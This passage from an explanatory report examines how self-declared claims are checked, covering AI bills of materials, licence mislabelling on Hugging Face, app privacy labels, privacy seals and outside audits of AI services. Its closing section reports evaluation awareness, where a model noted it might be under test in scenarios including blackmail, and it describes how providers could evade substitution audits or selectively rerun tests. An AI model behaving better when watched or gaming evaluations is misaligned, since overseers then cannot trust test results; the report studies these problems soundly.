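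A customer of the hosted chatbot has no file to hash. If the company switched to a cheaper base model, as in the earlier example, it could keep publishing the old model's hash, and the customer could not detect the change from the AI-BOM.

Training data is harder to check, even when the customer has every file. A hash can show that a dataset is the one listed, but not that the model was trained on it. A developer could attach a list of properly licensed datasets to a model trained on something else, and every hash would match. Checking which data the developer used would take evidence from the training process, such as a signed record made during training.

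A software bill of materials can be drawn from a lockfile. Developers have a practical reason to keep the lockfile accurate, because it determines which libraries the package manager installs. A model, however, behaves the same way whether the dataset section of its model card is accurate, outdated or invented.

An outsider can look up the components listed in an SBOM without inspecting the source code, but finding an unlisted component requires access to the software. This weakens an argument for machine-readable AI "nutrition labels" with standard measures of bias, energy use and the origin of data. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes these labels and cites SBOMs as a precedent because an SBOM travels with a product and lets others audit it without the source code. Confirming where a model's training data came from requires still more access than finding an unlisted component.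 A common format would make AI labels easier to compare, but buyers would still need other evidence to know whether to believe them.

### AI-BOMs made from public model pages

Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing AI models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records of 2.9 million models there and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran a bill of materials generator from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, on each one. The generator reads a model's page, produces a CycloneDX file and scores the file's completeness out of 100.

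The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. Coverage varied widely between fields.

| Information in the AI-BOM | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Model name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Hyperparameters (settings such as those chosen for training) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |
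| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use, performance metrics or information about training | 0% |

The average score overstates how informative the files are. The scoring system awards 20 points for four technical fields, such as the name and version of the file format, from which a buyer learns nothing about the model. Every file received all 20 points, which make up over a third of the average score. Almost every file also contained a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

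The zeros probably make developers look worse than they are. Many pages on Hugging Face have a section on intended use, so it is hard to believe that none of these models had one. The generator more likely failed to extract the information or put it in a different field. Generators can cause gaps in ordinary SBOMs too.

Developers who published more in one place tended to publish more in others. Of the models whose pages linked to a research paper, 65% also had named datasets, compared with 35% of the other models. Erfan and colleagues treat such links as a sign of better documentation, which seems reasonable, though they measured only whether information was present.

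## What does open-source licence compliance show about declared and actual practice?

Most of the more popular models on Hugging Face state a licence, but the stated licence can be wrong. Licences are one of the few subjects on which researchers have checked AI developers' declarations on a large scale. The declaration is short, often just a tag such as "MIT", and the model, dataset or program that carries it is often public. Many of the works its developer built on are also public, each with its own licence, so anyone can compare them with the declaration without the developer's help.

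A licence is a copyright owner's permission for others to use a work on certain conditions.

| Kind of licence | Examples | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0 | Keep the licence text and copyright notice |
| Copyleft | GPL | Release anything built on the work under the same terms |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA | Release adaptations under the same terms |
| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC | No commercial use |
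| AI-specific | OpenRAIL, Llama licences | No use for listed purposes, such as surveillance |

If a work has no licence, the owner keeps all rights.

A licence tag on a developer's own original work can hardly be false, because the owner decides the terms. When the work contains other people's material, the tag also implies that the developer had the right to offer that material on those terms, which may be false.

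### How scanners find licences and copied code

Licence scanners such as ScanCode search files for licence text. ScanCode compares the words in each file with an index of more than 32,000 licence texts and variants, and tolerates small differences in wording and layout. It also extracts copyright notices, which name the owner. The industry generally considers ScanCode the best tool of its kind, according to *The Software Heritage License Dataset (2022 Edition)* (2023), though without an independent benchmark to support that view.

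*From One to Hundreds* (2020), a study of JavaScript projects, checked 776 of ScanCode's results by hand and found 95% correct. Most errors came from files that named a licence only briefly. In one case ScanCode reported GPL-2.0 for a project that used MIT, a serious mistake because the GPL is far more demanding. The check covered only licences that ScanCode had reported, so it can't show how many the tool missed.

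Large audits also miss licences because they scan only files with likely names, such as LICENSE or README. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with full scans of 1,089 models, datasets and applications. In 6% of the full sample, and 15% of the applications, the filename-based scan missed every licence that the full scan found.

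Finding copied code requires a different method, because people often copy code without its licence. A scanner can calculate a hash of each file and look it up in an archive of public code. *Efficient Prior Publication Identification for Open Source Code* (2022) describes a scanner that also hashes whole folders, so it can skip the files inside any folder that matches. But an edited copy has a different hash, so this method misses it.

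Other tools compare fragments of code. The system in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) looks for the sources of AI-written code. It retrieves the 100 known snippets that most resemble a fragment, then ranks them with Winnowing, an algorithm that compares fingerprints taken from short stretches of text. A close match suggests copying but doesn't show who copied from whom.

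A software bill of materials generated only from declared dependencies would reveal little of this copying. In *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) traced copied files across nearly all public open-source code and found that dependency analysis could have detected only 2.43% of the reuse. They judged 39.4% of the project pairs to be at risk of non-compliance, particularly where licences were unclear or missing.

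Whether two licences conflict is a legal question, and software can only apply rules that someone has chosen. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, flagged a conflict whenever a product's licence was more permissive on any point than the licence of something it used. By this test, 52% of 68,778 supply chains contained a conflict. About 23% of the conflicts between applications and models were between MIT and Apache-2.0. These two licences differ on patents and attribution, but both allow almost any use, and other researchers put them in the same category and see no conflict. When the team reported 60 apparent conflicts to developers, the developers confirmed 11, denied nine and did not respond to 40.

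### OpenChain's two routes

Companies that use a lot of open-source code need a routine for handling its licences. ISO/IEC 5230, a standard developed by the OpenChain Project, sets requirements for that routine. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers the organisation's process, so a company can conform to it and still release a product with the wrong licence.

A company can certify its own conformance with ISO/IEC 5230, which ISO calls a declaration, by answering "yes" to every question on an online form. It alone is responsible for the accuracy of its answers. For the clause on conformance, the evidence OpenChain lists is a document in which the company affirms that it meets the requirements. Companies can instead pay for an independent assessment or a third-party certificate, but OpenChain recommends starting with self-certification and a narrow scope. OpenChain Project's *ISO/IEC 5230 Conformance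 Guide* calls third-party certification the most credible route but notes that self-certification is enough for many business customers.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether certified companies comply better than self-certified ones. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 80 papers on licence management and sorts them into work on licence identification, risk assessment and risk reduction. The review mentions OpenChain as a source of guidelines.

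Researchers could compare the routes fairly easily by scanning the public code of companies that took each one and counting the missing notices. They would also need scans from before each company conformed, because careful companies may be more likely to pay for a certificate.

### Wrong labels on datasets

The best early evidence on AI licences comes from *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which audited 1,858 datasets used to fine-tune language models. For each dataset, annotators looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. They then compared the result with the listings on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a catalogue of research papers and their materials.

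The sites stated no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. Depending on the site, the annotators found a licence for roughly 60% to 69% of the datasets listed without one.

Mahari and colleagues also report that listings were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These figures include restricted datasets that had no label, which are omissions rather than false statements. The paper's detailed results allow a count that leaves these out. On Hugging Face, 462 datasets had labels that allowed commercial use. The annotators agreed with 176 of these labels (38%), found no licence for the data in 164 cases, and found terms limiting the data to non-commercial or academic use in 122 (26%).

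Some of the 122 are debatable, because the team treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Even so, this is much stronger evidence of false declarations than the studies of company pledges could provide. It is weaker evidence about developers' honesty. The annotators accepted a Hugging Face label if the dataset's creators had uploaded it themselves, so most of the wrong labels probably came from people sharing someone else's work. Contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

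### Following licences into applications

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied what it calls licence drift, the loss of licence conditions as developers build on one another's work. The researchers collected the records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched GitHub for Python programs that named any of 9,112 popular models. They analysed the code to confirm that each program loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They then used a table of compatible licences to compare the licences at each step.

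| Step | Links with known licences | Flagged as violations |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 35.5% |
| Dataset to application | 204,307 | 25.0% |

These rates depend heavily on the compatibility table. For the same links between models and applications, a table based on the EU's licensing tool gave 3.2%, and one from an earlier study gave 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the older tables overlook AI-specific licences, and their results support this. About 85% of the violations they found at this step involved a permissively licensed application that used a model with an AI-specific licence. Without these cases, the rate would fall from 35.5% to about 5%.

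Many of those cases may not be violations, so the 35.5% is better read as the share of links that need a closer look. AI-specific licences commonly require an application to include the model's terms, but the developer can license the application's own code differently. A program that loads a model by name can also download it from Hugging Face when it runs, so its developer may never distribute the model, and the MIT tag may correctly describe everything the developer wrote.

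*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. It checked whether each kind of licence was kept along the chain, without assessing compatibility. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three components had no declared licence. Of the chains with a licence at every step, 37.5% lost at least one kind along the way. Share-alike terms reached the application in 4.7% of the chains that began with them, and each other restrictive kind did so in less than 7% of the chains that began with it.

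Permissive licences survived in 95.1% of cases. This doesn't show that developers were careful with them, because the rate would be 100% if every developer chose MIT without reading anything.

### How one condition disappears

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 converts sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings. Suppose the chatbot company from the earlier example uses it to find the help article closest to a customer's question. One condition could disappear as follows:

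1. The creators of a dataset release it under a share-alike licence. Three of the 21 datasets that the model's developers say they used have such terms.
2. The developers train the model on this data and label it Apache-2.0, which has no share-alike condition.
3. The chatbot company reads the model's label, keeps the required notices and releases its own code under MIT.

A scan of the finished product would show only MIT and Apache-2.0 licences, which most reviewers would accept. To find the share-alike terms, the company would have to open the model's page and look up the licence of every dataset listed there. It would also learn that nine of the 21 datasets have no declared licence.

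Courts have not settled whether a trained model is legally an adaptation of its training data, so the share-alike terms may not apply to the model. But the company also told the registry that it uses "only licensed training data", and the nine unlicensed datasets leave that declaration unsupported.

Jewitt and colleagues found 1,656 applications that use this model. Since the model has 21 datasets, it could account for as many as 34,776 of the chains in the study, or 15%. The percentages therefore reflect a small number of very popular works more than the habits of a typical developer. This concentration also makes the problem easier to fix, because a tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a declared licence used a dataset without one.

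### Labels without licences

Even when a permissive label is correct, developers often omit what the licence requires. In their *Permissive-Washing* audit, Jewitt and colleagues looked for the full licence text and a copyright notice in works labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. Both were present in 74.2% of applications on GitHub, but in only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models on Hugging Face. Of 462 entries from fifteen of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both.

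Leaving out the text of the MIT licence is a minor fault, since anyone can find it online. The copyright notice is harder to replace because it names the owner whom later users must credit.

The gap between the two sites probably exists because software developers on GitHub customarily put a LICENSE file in every project, while Hugging Face prompts them for a tag on the model's page. Under Hugging Face's policy, they should also include the licence text, but the site doesn't enforce this. Developers seem to supply little beyond what they are prompted for, and the same is likely to happen in an AI registry that provides a tick-box but no space for evidence.

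### Who gets false labels corrected

Outsiders do most of the enforcement, and copyright owners are in the strongest position to do it. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the creator of free model-railway software sued a man who had used its code in a commercial product without following the licence. The court held that breaking the licence's terms was copyright infringement, as Jahanshahi and colleagues recount.

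The volunteer developers of BusyBox, a set of small software tools under the GPL, sued several companies that had built it into their products without supplying the source code or the licence text. Anyone who bought one of the products could confirm that these were missing. Many of the companies settled by agreeing to release the code and comply with the licence.

Developers can recognise their own code in a rival's product. Li and colleagues cite the accusation that TikTok Live Studio, a streaming program, used code from the free program OBS Studio in breach of the GPL.

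Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, is a clear example of a false licence label on AI data. It circulated under an MIT licence, although the books' owners had given no such permission. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, a group that acts for copyright owners, forced its withdrawal. Jewitt and colleagues list Claude, LLaMA and BloombergGPT among the models trained on it, and withdrawing the dataset did not change those models. In a later case against Anthropic, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

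Outsiders who own no copyright have to rely on persuasion. Wang, Chen and colleagues reported 60 licence conflicts to developers, who had fixed eight when the study appeared. One was in a popular model for detecting prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text), which was labelled Apache-2.0 although its training data was licensed only for non-commercial use. The researchers had chosen active, widely used projects, so reports to ordinary projects would probably lead to fewer fixes. They also found that half of the licence discussions they sampled about models on Hugging Face were still open, compared with 12% for applications on GitHub.

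### What AI registries could borrow

A registry could ask each company to name its base model and training datasets, then look up their licences automatically. Jewitt and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face and GitHub display such information and warn users about mismatches. The check would take little work, and the chatbot company would have learned from it about the nine unlicensed datasets. Someone would still have to judge each warning, because the results depend heavily on the rules.

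Checking a model's licence against those of its training datasets would work only for companies that disclose their data. Of the 1.9 million models in the *Permissive-Washing* audit's starting sample, only 7.1% named any training datasets. Studies that trace licences from datasets to models can find faults only in these models, so a developer can avoid scrutiny by leaving the dataset field empty. A registry that published mismatches without requiring disclosure would give companies a reason to disclose less. Even if disclosure were mandatory, a company could omit a dataset, and outsiders usually can't inspect private training data to find out.

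Safety claims also lack a natural enforcer. A false licence label harms a copyright owner, who may recognise the work and can sue. If the chatbot company falsely declares that it tested its product for safety, the customers who relied on the claim may never find out.

A correct licence tag does not show that a model is safe. A developer can have permission to use every file in a training set and still produce a model that gives dangerous medical advice. Some AI-specific licences forbid using a model for medical decisions, but this restricts users and does not prevent the model from answering medical questions.

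## Do self-declared privacy labels and seals match what products do?

Before installing an app, a phone user can read a short privacy label in the app store, where the developer lists the data the app collects. Outsiders can check this label, unlike most safety claims, because anyone with a phone and the right software can watch what an app sends.

### What the stores ask and what they check

Both main app stores require privacy labels. Apple's labels, introduced in December 2020, have separate categories for data used to track people across other companies' apps and websites, data linked to a person's identity, and data not linked to it. Apple's *About privacy information on the App Store* describes the information as "self-reported by the developer". According to Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store*, developers must also cover the practices of partners whose code they build into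 the app.

Google's version, the Data safety section, took effect in July 2022 and lists collected and shared data separately. Google tells developers, "You alone are responsible for making complete and accurate declarations". Google reviews the form along with the app, but says it can't determine on a developer's behalf how the developer handles data.

Google and Apple both do some checking. *Issue found*, a post on a developers' forum, reproduces a notice in which Google told a developer it had detected user data leaving the device without being disclosed on the form. After the Washington Post found false labels in early 2021, Apple said it audits labels and can reject updates or remove apps, according to MacRumors' *Apple Offers Developers Clarification on Some App Privacy Data Reporting Requirements* (2021). Neither the notice nor Apple's reply gives the share of labels checked.

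A truthful label can leave out data that an app uses. Apple counts data as collected only if it leaves the device and the developer or a partner can access it for an extended period. Google exempts data that a server processes only momentarily, and messages encrypted so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Google also doesn't require developers to declare data as "shared" if it goes to a service provider working for them, or if the user agreed to the transfer inside the app.

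### How researchers test a label

Suppose the chatbot company from the earlier example releases a phone app and declares that it shares no data with third parties. Researchers could test this as follows:

1. They download the app and save a copy of its label on the same day.
2. They route the phone's internet traffic through a computer they control, and install a certificate that makes the phone trust that computer. The computer can then decrypt most of the traffic before passing it on.
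3. They set up the phone with recognisable data, such as an invented name and email address.
4. They run the app while software presses its buttons.
5. They search the traffic for the planted data, including scrambled versions of it, and note who received it.
6. They sort what they found into the label's categories and compare the two.

If the invented email address turns up in a message to an advertising company, the declaration is probably false.

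Operating an app can reveal much more network traffic than leaving it open untouched. In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, which has no built-in way for software to operate it. They built a Bluetooth device that imitates a mouse and used motors to press the headset's buttons. The 50 apps they tested this way made 405 distinct network requests when left untouched and 1,276 when the system explored them.

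Xiong and colleagues also searched these apps by hand and found 157 undisclosed data flows. The automated test caught 151 of them, or 96%, but that rate doesn't account for flows the search by hand missed. Both methods would miss data that the researchers couldn't decrypt or recognise, and neither could find a transfer that an app makes only after weeks of use.

### How many labels fail?

Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024) report the largest traffic test of Google's labels in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*. They started with 4,986 free Android apps and tested them in four rounds of five-minute runs between September 2022 and September 2023. In the last round, 81% of the remaining apps had at least one mismatch with their label.

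That figure overstates how often labels break Google's rules. To find undeclared collection, the researchers recorded when an app read data on the phone, whether or not it sent the data anywhere, but Google doesn't require developers to declare data that stays on the phone. Their separate analysis of network traffic found undeclared sharing in 44% of apps. This includes transfers that Google exempts, because the researchers considered the exemptions too generous and ignored them, but they would have missed heavily encrypted data. The 44% is therefore a better measure of how often a label would surprise a user than of how many developers broke the rules.

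Arkalakis and colleagues could test 99 of Google's own apps and found mismatches in 47, a lower rate than the 81% they found overall. They traced none of the mismatches in Google's apps to other companies' code. Either Google's developers also had trouble with Google's form, or many of the mismatches fall under the exemptions.

In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) found problems with Apple's privacy labels for 3,423 of 5,102 iOS apps (67%). They also checked whether each label gave the right purpose, such as advertising or analytics, so an app could fail despite listing all its data. They couldn't run all 366,685 apps they had collected, so they concentrated on those that used sensitive data or had labels that conflicted with their privacy policies. This makes 67% a poor estimate for the whole store.

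The newest test gives little sign of improvement. Xiong and colleagues ran 324 Vision Pro apps for 20 minutes each, and 188 of them (58%) sent data that didn't match the app's label, privacy policy or privacy manifest, a machine-readable declaration inside the app. Among the 247 apps that sent any data, the rate was 76%. An earlier study of Meta's Quest headsets found almost the same overall rate, 58.6%.

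About a fifth of the Vision Pro apps (64) had a label stating that the app did not collect a type of data that it then sent. These are the strongest candidates for false declarations, since the others mostly left something out. The undeclared data was usually mundane, such as device identifiers and records of how people used the app. The researchers found no app sending raw readings from the headset's sensors.

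### Too little, too much or the wrong box

Other researchers compare the label with the app's privacy policy, which takes much less work than running the app. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,400 policies for Android games with the label of the most downloaded game each policy covered. The policy and the label listed different data in 53% of cases, and in about 61% for apps other than games.

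This method compares two self-declarations, so it can't show which is wrong. The policy may often be too broad. On average, the labels included 24% of the types of data that the policies said the games collected, while the policies included 82% of the types on the labels. About 65% of the games shared a policy with another game. A company with 20 games may write one policy to cover all of them, so the label for a simple card game can omit half of the data types in the policy and still be accurate.

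In *Disclosure Divergence*, Khatun and Bello (2026) report an even higher rate. In over 90% of 6,051 Android apps, the label omitted at least one kind of data collection that the policy seemed to mention. A language model read the policies, and about 9% of the categories it marked as collected were wrong when checked against human readings. If such errors fall at random, there is an almost even chance that the model misread at least one category in a policy where it marked seven. Labels and policies disagreed on an average of 33% of all entries on collection, a measure that is less sensitive to a single misreading.

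| Study | Compared with the label | Sample | Apps with a mismatch | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkalakis and colleagues | Network traffic | Nearly 4,000 Android apps in the last round | 44% | Counts transfers that Google exempts |
| Xiao and colleagues | Traffic and code | 5,102 iOS apps | 67% | Concentrated on apps likely to have problems |
| Xiong and colleagues | Traffic | 324 Vision Pro apps | 58% | Includes mismatches with policies and manifests |
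| Silva and colleagues | Privacy policy | 3,400 Android games | 53% | Policies are often too broad |
| Khatun and Bello | Privacy policy | 6,051 Android apps | Over 90% | A few misread policies can raise the rate sharply |

Some labels declare more data than the app collects. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) found both under-reporting and over-reporting among 1.1 million Android apps. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) compared the code of 20 apps with their labels and cites Instagram as an example of over-reporting and the messaging app Signal as an example of under-reporting. But code analysis shows what data an app could read, not what it sends, and Google doesn't require labels to declare the kind of encrypted messages that Signal is known for. Over-declaring protects a company from accusations of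 hiding something, but it makes the label less useful to someone choosing between two apps.

Many omissions come from code that the developer didn't write. App makers use other companies' ready-made code, called software development kits (SDKs), to show adverts, take payments or measure usage. Arkalakis and colleagues traced 59% of undeclared data collection to outside code and 41% to the app's own. SDK suppliers publish guidance on what their code collects, but Xiao and colleagues found that 14 of the 18 guides they examined were wrong, incomplete or vague. The analytics company Flurry collected precise locations through its SDK in 76 apps but didn't tell developers in its guide to declare location, so a developer who followed the guide in good faith would have made a false declaration.

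Developers also disagree with researchers about the categories. Xiong and colleagues found contact details for the makers of 119 of the 188 apps and received ten replies. One developer corrected a label that had left out user IDs. Another argued that "Usage Data" already covered a device identifier sent to an analytics company, although Apple has a separate category for device identifiers. Several said they had relied on what SDK suppliers told them. Apple reproduced the researchers' findings. Ten replies are too few to show how many of the mismatches were honest mistakes.

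Labels can also go out of date. In *Because I didn’t touch these and even don’t know why I should*, Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues (2026) followed 926,240 apps in Apple's store and found that fewer than 6% changed their labels in four years. Of the changes, 41.7% added data used for tracking. Developers said they often couldn't see what outside code did with data, and many valued the labels for marketing their apps as privacy-friendly. An unchanged label may still be right if the app hasn't changed. But Android developers seldom corrected wrong labels. Between March and June 2023, Arkalakis and colleagues saw 81 apps lose all their mismatches and 72 apps that had none acquire some.

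### The same test on AI assistants

In *Data Exposure from LLM Apps*, Jaff, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied similar methods to custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose. Many can call outside services, known as Actions, to do things like book a flight or search a database. They compared the data that 2,596 Actions requested with the Actions' privacy policies. Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed what they collected.

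The study compared documents because users can't intercept the data an Action receives, which travels from OpenAI's servers to the outside service without passing through the user's device. It shows what data Actions requested, but not whether users supplied it.

AI assistants that run inside a web browser are easier to test. In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), Vekaria, Canino and colleagues intercepted the traffic of several popular assistants. Some sent the full contents of the page a person was viewing to the developer's servers, sometimes including what the person had typed into forms. Some also sent people's questions to outside trackers such as Google Analytics.

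A traffic test can disprove a claim that no data leaves the device, but it would be much less help with the chatbot company's claim that it doesn't train on user data. The test could show that the app sends conversations to the company, which any customer would expect. It wouldn't show whether the company then forwards them to the base model's supplier, because that traffic would pass between two servers and never reach the customer's phone. It also couldn't confirm the claim about training, because the app would send the same data whether the company deleted each conversation after replying or trained a new model on it.

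### TRUSTe and adverse selection

A company can also pay an outsider to vouch for its privacy or security. Google has a badge for apps that have passed an independent security review. In 2023, it announced a banner that would point users to the badge when they searched for VPN apps, which hide internet traffic from the local network (Android Developers Blog, 2023). In September 2023, Arkalakis and colleagues found mismatches in nine of 27 apps with such a review (33%), compared with 81% of all the apps they tested. The sample of reviewed apps is small, and the badge may have attracted developers who were already careful. Google also warns that the review may not check the accuracy of the label.

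A privacy seal can attract untrustworthy companies. TRUSTe, founded in 1997, sold websites privacy seals to display. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Edelman tested whether sites with a seal were safer to use. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, downloaded their programs and entered a new email address in each sign-up form to measure how much junk mail it received. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if SiteAdvisor found serious problems such as spam or spyware.

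By this measure, 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites. The gap remained when Edelman accounted for the sites' popularity.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, a term from insurance economics, where the people most eager to buy cover tend to be those most likely to claim. A famous shop gains little from a privacy seal because customers already trust it, while an unknown site that plans to send a lot of junk mail gains much more. A strict certifier would turn that site away, but if a certifier asks for little more than a fee and a suitable privacy policy, the least trustworthy sites have the strongest reason to apply. Sites with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter entry rules, didn't show the same pattern.

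Almost 95% of the certified sites passed, so the result doesn't mean that a TRUSTe seal was a sign of a bad site. Edelman's measure also differs from what TRUSTe certified. A site could say in its policy that it would share visitors' addresses with advertisers, and it would keep that promise even if the visitors then got a lot of spam. TRUSTe could fairly say that its seal covered only whether a site followed its policy. But most visitors who saw a seal with "trust" in its name probably expected more than an accurate policy.

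TRUSTe also told the public that it reviewed every certified company each year, but it missed some of these reviews. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of them between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 in a settlement. It said that the missed reviews involved customers with multi-year contracts and made up less than a tenth of those due, and that the problem had ended before the settlement. Even if that was true, visitors to a site with the seal could not tell whether TRUSTe had reviewed the company that year.

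### Self-certification for transatlantic data

EU law restricts sending personal data to countries with weaker privacy protection. Since 2000, US companies have been able to receive this data by joining one of three successive voluntary schemes: Safe Harbor, Privacy Shield (from 2016) and the Data Privacy Framework (from 2023). To join, a company declares to the US Department of Commerce that it follows the scheme's privacy principles. It renews the declaration every year and appears on a public list. The FTC can treat a false claim of membership as deception.

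In *The US Safe Harbor – Fact or Fiction?* (2008), Connolly checked the 1,597 entries on the first list and found 1,109 current members after removing duplicates and lapsed companies. Only 348 met the scheme's most basic requirements, such as naming an independent body to handle complaints. Another 206 companies falsely claimed on their websites to be members. These checks required only the list and the companies' public policies.

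In January 2014, the FTC settled with 12 companies, including three American football teams, that had let their membership lapse but still claimed to have it. The FTC said this did not necessarily mean they had broken the privacy principles. The companies paid no fines and promised not to misrepresent their membership again. By contrast, a defence supplier with a false security score can owe millions.

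The Department of Commerce tightened its checks under Privacy Shield. It reviewed applications before listing companies, searched for false claims of membership and, by 2019, spot-checked about 30 companies a month. In its review that year, the European Commission welcomed the spot checks but said they tended to cover formalities, such as whether a company's privacy policy was still online.

Those checks would not have caught Flo, a period-tracking app whose maker had joined Privacy Shield. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal intercepted the app's traffic and found that it sent Facebook data showing when a user was having her period or hoped to become pregnant. The FTC later alleged that the company had broken its promises to users and violated several of the Privacy Shield principles. The company settled in 2021 without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to an independent review of its privacy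 practices.

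## Which claims about an AI system can be verified, and with what access?

Researchers could test privacy labels because an app's traffic passes through the user's own phone. Most of what an AI company declares concerns its own servers, where outsiders see only what the company lets them see. The claims a checker can verify therefore depend on the checker's access. Anyone can read public documents. Further levels of access add, in order, queries to the live system, internal records and staff, the model's weights, its training data and logs, and the hardware. Each level generally takes more of the company's time or reveals more of its confidential information.

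### Public documents

A developer usually describes a large model's tests and risks in a system card published at release. To check a claim against the card, a reader finds the test the claim is based on, notes the version and settings, and looks for the number of attempts.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. The value of a 0% result depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails each attempt with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a model with no failures in 30 attempts could still have a failure rate of nearly 10%, but after 3,000 attempts without a failure, the rate is unlikely to exceed 0.1%.

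Readers can't always do this calculation. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra system card gave "barely any details" about an internal test of how often the model invents facts, and omitted the number of test items. They also described how companies can re-run tests under different conditions to get better scores. A company can therefore publish a real score and keep the worse ones private.

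Test results also depend on the model's settings. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and its capability tests at the highest. Because OpenAI disclosed this, readers know that the safety scores don't describe the model when it reasons at length. But they can't verify from the disclosure alone that OpenAI ran the tests as described.

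### Queries to the live system

Anyone with an account can repeat a safety test. The tester writes a set of prompts, sends each one several times because answers vary, grades the answers by a fixed rule and repeats the test later. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used 500 prompts per test on a small Llama model and found toxic output in 2.4% of cases. With 500 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.1%, so a rise to 3.5% the next month could easily be chance.

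Queries can also reveal whether a service runs the model it names. The difficulty is that honest providers change a model's output too, for example by adding hidden instructions or adjusting the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this:

1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and keeps one answer to each.
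2. The auditor runs a copy of the named model and calculates how improbable each answer is under it.
3. The auditor finds the one temperature at which the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This absorbs most of the effect of the provider's settings.
4. The auditor counts the answers that still look very improbable and compares the count with a threshold set using honest configurations.

The score for an answer is *z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²). Here *s*ₜ is the surprisal (negative log probability) of the word or word fragment at position *t*. *H*ₜ is the average surprisal the model would produce at that position, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprisal. An answer counts as improbable if *z* is above 3.

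The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 services that appeared honest. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). The researchers simulated substitution by mixing answers from different models, so these detection rates don't come from providers known to have cheated.

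The test was weakest when the substitute answers came from an older release of the same model. When the developer's own platform served that release and the auditor sent requests as a typical user would, the test caught none of the 10% substitutions, even after the auditor doubled the requests to 400. It caught 69% when another company served the same older release.

The auditor also needs a copy of the named model, which rules out closed models unless the supplier helps. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that tests based on log probabilities, the model's likelihood scores for each word, offer stronger guarantees, but many services don't reveal these scores. A dishonest provider could route prompts that look like tests to the real model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

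The test is harder to use on the chatbot company from the earlier example because the company has adapted its base model. An honest adaptation changes the answers, so an auditor with only the original model might mistake it for a substitution. Developers also disclose some substitutions. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A registry that asks for "the base model" needs to specify whether such fallbacks count.

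### Models that recognise tests

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves better when it is being tested. Developers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test. Anthropic withheld full results from three extreme scenarios used to test Claude Haiku 4.5, including one about blackmail. It explained that the model had often written that it might be in a test, so the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

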